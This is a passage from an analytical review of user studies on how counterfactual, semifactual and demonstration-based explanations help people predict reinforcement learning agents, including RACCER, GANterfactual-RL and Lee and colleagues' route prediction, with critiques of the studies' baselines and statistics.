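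The counterfactual trajectories therefore helped by making people less likely to hold a false belief. The average doesn't show whether the trajectories also taught people how the agent behaves. Ten people who guessed would average about 33%, but ten people would average 36% if four were right nine times out of ten and six always wrongly expected success. We would need the individual scores to tell these cases apart. Some answers also seem to be missing, because the averages aren't whole percentages, as they would be if ten people had each answered ten questions.

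A lack of information is unlikely to explain the low score. If the rooms were about equal in size, an average of two or three of the ten counterfactual trajectories would have started in the room the questions were about. Frost and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk workers probably have little experience with reinforcement learning and little time to study an agent. They suggest testing developers, who could spend longer on the task.

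In a second task, participants predicted only whether the agent would reach its goal from a given state. Frost and colleagues used two agents, one that could succeed only from the top-left room and one that could succeed only from the bottom-right room, and asked about all four rooms. Accuracy was 63% after random runs (19 people), 64% after critical states (17 people) and 69% after counterfactual trajectories (21 people). These differences were not significant, and the largest was little more than half a question per person.

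All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but always predicting failure would have been more accurate. Each agent failed from three of the four rooms, so this rule would be right 75% of the time if the questions covered the rooms equally. Even the people who watched the counterfactual trajectories did worse than the rule, although most of those trajectories would have ended in failure and were therefore evidence for it.

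### Predicting the next move

Gajcin and Dusparic ran a larger study with the five-by-five grid in which an agent has to shoot a dragon. They recruited 153 people through Prolific, another website for paid studies, and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. Before the study began, participants learned the rules, saw examples of counterfactual explanations and answered questions to show they had understood.

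One group of 63 people saw counterfactual states from RACCER, which searches for states that the agent can reach. The other 58 saw states from GANterfactual-RL, which generates an altered scene directly. Each participant studied ten states for each of two agents. Every state came with the agent's action and two altered states, one in which the agent would chop and one in which it would shoot. After studying an agent, participants predicted its action in ten new states without seeing any explanations.

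The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly and the GANterfactual-RL group predicted 70.94%, a difference of about one action in 20. A one-tailed test gave a p-value of 0.0185, and a two-tailed test would have given about 0.037.

Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that counterfactuals designed for reinforcement learning help people understand and predict agents better. But their study can only show that one kind of counterfactual did better than another, because it follows Huber and colleagues' design without the group that saw no counterfactuals. Participants in both groups also saw which action the agent took in each of the ten states, and they may have learned more from that than from the altered states.

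If participants could choose from all six actions, random guessing would have scored about 17%. Both groups did far better, but anyone who knows the rules can often predict what a competent agent will do. For example, when nothing stands between the agent and the dragon, shooting wins the game at once. Gajcin and Dusparic chose states with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which at first returned mostly states in which the agent should shoot, so they modified it to get more variety. If shooting was still correct in half of the test states, someone who always answered "shoot" would have scored 50%.

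The five-point difference may also have little to do with whether the agent could reach the states. Unlike GANterfactual-RL, RACCER filters out invalid states. If GANterfactual-RL's pictures were no better here than in Gajcin and Dusparic's other tests with this game, about four in ten gave people false information about when the agent chops or shoots. RACCER's pictures also tend to change fewer features, which may have made them easier to read. One could test whether reachability matters by removing the invalid states from both sets and comparing pictures with similar numbers of changes.

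In another respect, the study favoured GANterfactual-RL. Gajcin and Dusparic showed people only realistic states, although the method often generates states that break the rules of this game (about two thirds of the time in Gajcin's later tests). An ordinary user would see those states too, unless someone filtered them out.

The participants saw states from RACCER's original tree search, so it is unknown whether the faster evolutionary versions, which can handle larger problems, would help people too.

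### Predicting an agent without recognising it

After studying both agents, participants chose which one they would use to keep costs as low as possible and which one to finish as quickly as possible. According to Gajcin, the agents had learned from different rewards. One agent received the same penalty for chopping down a wall as for a tree, so it chops through walls to save time. The other received five times the penalty for a wall, so it walks around them.

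People who had seen RACCER's states chose the right agent 53.17% of the time, compared with 58.62% for GANterfactual-RL and 50% for guessing. The test showed no advantage for RACCER (p = 0.6509). With two questions per person, these figures correspond to 67 correct answers out of 126 for RACCER and 68 out of 116 for GANterfactual-RL. If some people knew both answers and everyone else guessed, about 6% of the RACCER group and 17% of the GANterfactual-RL group would have known both.

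Gajcin suggests that a counterfactual state explains a single action, so it is better suited to prediction than to judging an agent's overall preferences. She notes that Huber and colleagues also found no improvement when people had to choose between agents, but their task depended partly on knowing how scoring works in Pacman. In this study, the two questions named exactly the qualities on which the agents differed, so missing knowledge of the game is a less likely explanation for the lack of improvement.

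The altered states probably contained some useful clues. Those in which the first agent would chop should show walls as well as trees, while those for the second agent should show mostly trees. But viewers would have had to notice this pattern across ten pictures and remember it while they studied the other agent. Showing both agents side by side in the same scene, with a wall in the way, would remove most of that difficulty.

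People correctly predicted more than 70% of actions but could barely tell the agents apart, possibly because the agents act alike in most of the test states and knowing the game is enough to predict either one. Separate scores for the states where the agents act differently would show how much people had learned about each agent. An explanation that improved only those scores could be useful even if it barely changed the overall average.

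Gajcin and Dusparic also asked participants to rate the explanations on seven qualities. The RACCER group rated their explanations significantly higher for usefulness (p = 0.0057), completeness (p = 0.0095) and detail (p = 0.0190). The differences were not significant for actionability (p = 0.0729), reliability (p = 0.1446) or trustworthiness (p = 0.7901). Only the difference in usefulness would remain significant after a strict correction for seven comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.007.

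The actionability rating is surprising because RACCER is designed to find states that the agent can reach. Participants saw the altered states but not the actions that lead to them, so they may not have noticed that RACCER's states were easier to reach. Showing the path to each state could help people notice this, and would give them more of the agent's possible behaviour to learn from.

### Predictions after "even if" explanations

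Gajcin and colleagues used the same game to study semifactuals, which describe changes that would not have altered the agent's choice. They divided 90 people into three groups. Two groups saw semifactuals from the researchers' own methods, SGRL-Advance and SGRL-Rewind, and the third saw semifactuals from S-GEN, a method designed for classifiers. Participants studied nine examples that explained why the agent had not chopped or shot and then predicted its action in new states.

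The SGRL-Advance group was right 77.58% of the time, the SGRL-Rewind group 75.00% and the S-GEN group 68.62%. These differences were not significant, which may be because the groups were smaller than in the RACCER study, where a smaller gap than the nine points between SGRL-Advance and S-GEN was significant. If each group had 30 people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a one-tailed test would miss a real difference of nine points about half the time.

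The study again had no group without explanations. Its scores were similar to those from the RACCER study, where people predicted 71% to 76% of actions in the same game. This might mean that semifactuals are about as helpful as counterfactuals, or that neither helps much beyond knowing the rules and seeing how the agent acts. The scores aren't enough to tell which, because the studies used different participants and different examples.

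Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the three methods either. Gajcin and colleagues describe the ratings as high because all were above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the midpoint of that scale is 3, so a rating just above 2.5 would be slightly unfavourable. They suggest that the task may have been too simple to show the advantages of methods designed for agents. If people can predict most actions from the rules, there is less room for improvement, but this would also apply to the counterfactuals in the RACCER study.

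### Predicting a whole route

Lee and colleagues asked people to predict a robot's entire route instead of its next action. An answer counted as correct only if the route was optimal for the robot, so random moves would rarely succeed. The participants never saw counterfactual trajectories, which the program used only to choose which real routes to show.

The study covered three games: the delivery task, a game with two kinds of tile that carried different penalties, and a game with a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each step. Abstract shapes and colours stood in for the objects, so participants could not rely on what they knew about mud or batteries. They knew which features affected the reward but had to work out the weights from five demonstrations in each of the first two games and seven in the third. They could watch the demonstrations again before the test.

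Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people through Prolific and divided them equally between four groups. Two groups saw demonstrations that the program chose based on what the viewer was likely to expect. The other two saw demonstrations from an older method, which considers only deviations of a single action. In one group of each pair, the demonstrations introduced the reward features gradually.

For each game, participants then predicted two easy, two medium and two hard routes. Lee and colleagues measured difficulty by assuming that viewers had learned which features were good or bad, but not how much each mattered. A test is easy if most of the weights such a viewer might consider lead to the correct route. By this measure, the second of the delivery robot's two mud scenes is an easier test than the first, if we ignore recharging. When the viewer knows only that mud and steps both carry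 penalties, about 84% of the possible weights make the robot drive through the wider patch in the second scene, while only about 30% make it take the detour in the first.

The measure worked well, with people correctly predicting 86% of the easy routes, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. Their confidence also fell as the tests became harder (correlation of −0.36). How the program chose the demonstrations made no significant difference overall, but demonstrations based on the viewer's expectations lowered accuracy on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002) and raised it on hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048).

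The results for the four groups make the loss on easy tests look less like a general effect:

| How the program chose demonstrations | Features introduced gradually? | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Older method | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Viewer's expectations | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Viewer's expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

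All of the loss comes from the group that saw demonstrations based on expectations without a gradual introduction. The group that had both the demonstrations and the gradual introduction did as well as any other on easy tests and had the highest average on hard ones. But its lead across all tests was small, and the overall differences between the four groups were not significant (p = 0.12).

Lee and colleagues suggest that the first demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected, which made them hard to understand. This fits the table, because a gradual introduction limits how much a viewer has to learn at once. They also suggest that greater mental effort may go with better results on hard tests and overall. The group given both expectation-based demonstrations and a gradual introduction reported the most effort (a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 2 in every other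 group). It also had the highest averages on hard tests and overall, though these leads were not significant.

The loss on easy tests may instead come from an adjustment to the experiment. If Lee and colleagues had always chosen the most informative demonstrations, the group without a gradual introduction would have seen fewer demonstrations than the others. To give every group the same number, they used less informative demonstrations for this group in two of the games, aiming for 70% of the maximum gain at each step. The complete sets should still have conveyed as much information as those for the other groups. But the method would normally have chosen different demonstrations, so the group's low score may not reflect how the method works in ordinary use.

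People may also have applied a surprising lesson too widely. A viewer who remembers a detour around mud may expect detours everywhere and so get the second scene wrong, where driving straight is correct under most weights. The routes people predicted could show whether this happened. If it did, their mistakes would resemble the demonstrations that surprised them, whereas people who had failed to understand would make more varied mistakes.

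The gain on hard tests also calls for some caution because Lee and colleagues excluded four people with unusually poor results. The group sizes show that all four had seen demonstrations based on the viewer's expectations. If they had all failed every hard test, including them would lower the average from 44% to about 42%. With a p-value of 0.048, even this small change could make the gain non-significant. It is also unclear whether these people would have done badly with any demonstrations or whether this kind had confused them.

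### What the scores can be compared with

The table gives the main results of the prediction studies. The chance figures assume that participants were equally likely to guess each available answer, and that all six actions were available in the dragon grid.

| Study and task | Chance | Comparison group saw | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and colleagues, choose the real continuation | 33% | Random runs or critical states | 10 per group | 36%, against 4% and 15% |
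| Frost and colleagues, predict success or failure | 50% | Random runs or critical states | 21, against 19 and 17 | 69%, against 63% and 64% (not significant) |
| Gajcin and Dusparic, predict the next action | 17% | GANterfactual-RL | 63, against 58 | 76%, against 71% |
| Gajcin and colleagues, predict the next action | 17% | S-GEN | 90 in three groups | 78% and 75%, against 69% (not significant) |
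| Lee and colleagues, predict an easy route | Near 0% | Demonstrations from the older method | 104, against 108 | 83%, against 90% |
| Lee and colleagues, predict a hard route | Near 0% | Demonstrations from the older method | 104, against 108 | 44%, against 37% |

Every comparison group saw some form of explanation or demonstration. The random runs in Frost and colleagues' study come closest to ordinary practice, since developers often watch an agent before deciding whether to use it. But the group that saw them predicted so poorly that a method could beat it without enabling people to predict much. In the dragon grid, the comparison groups already predicted about seven in ten actions correctly, but nobody measured how many of those actions people could have predicted from the rules alone.
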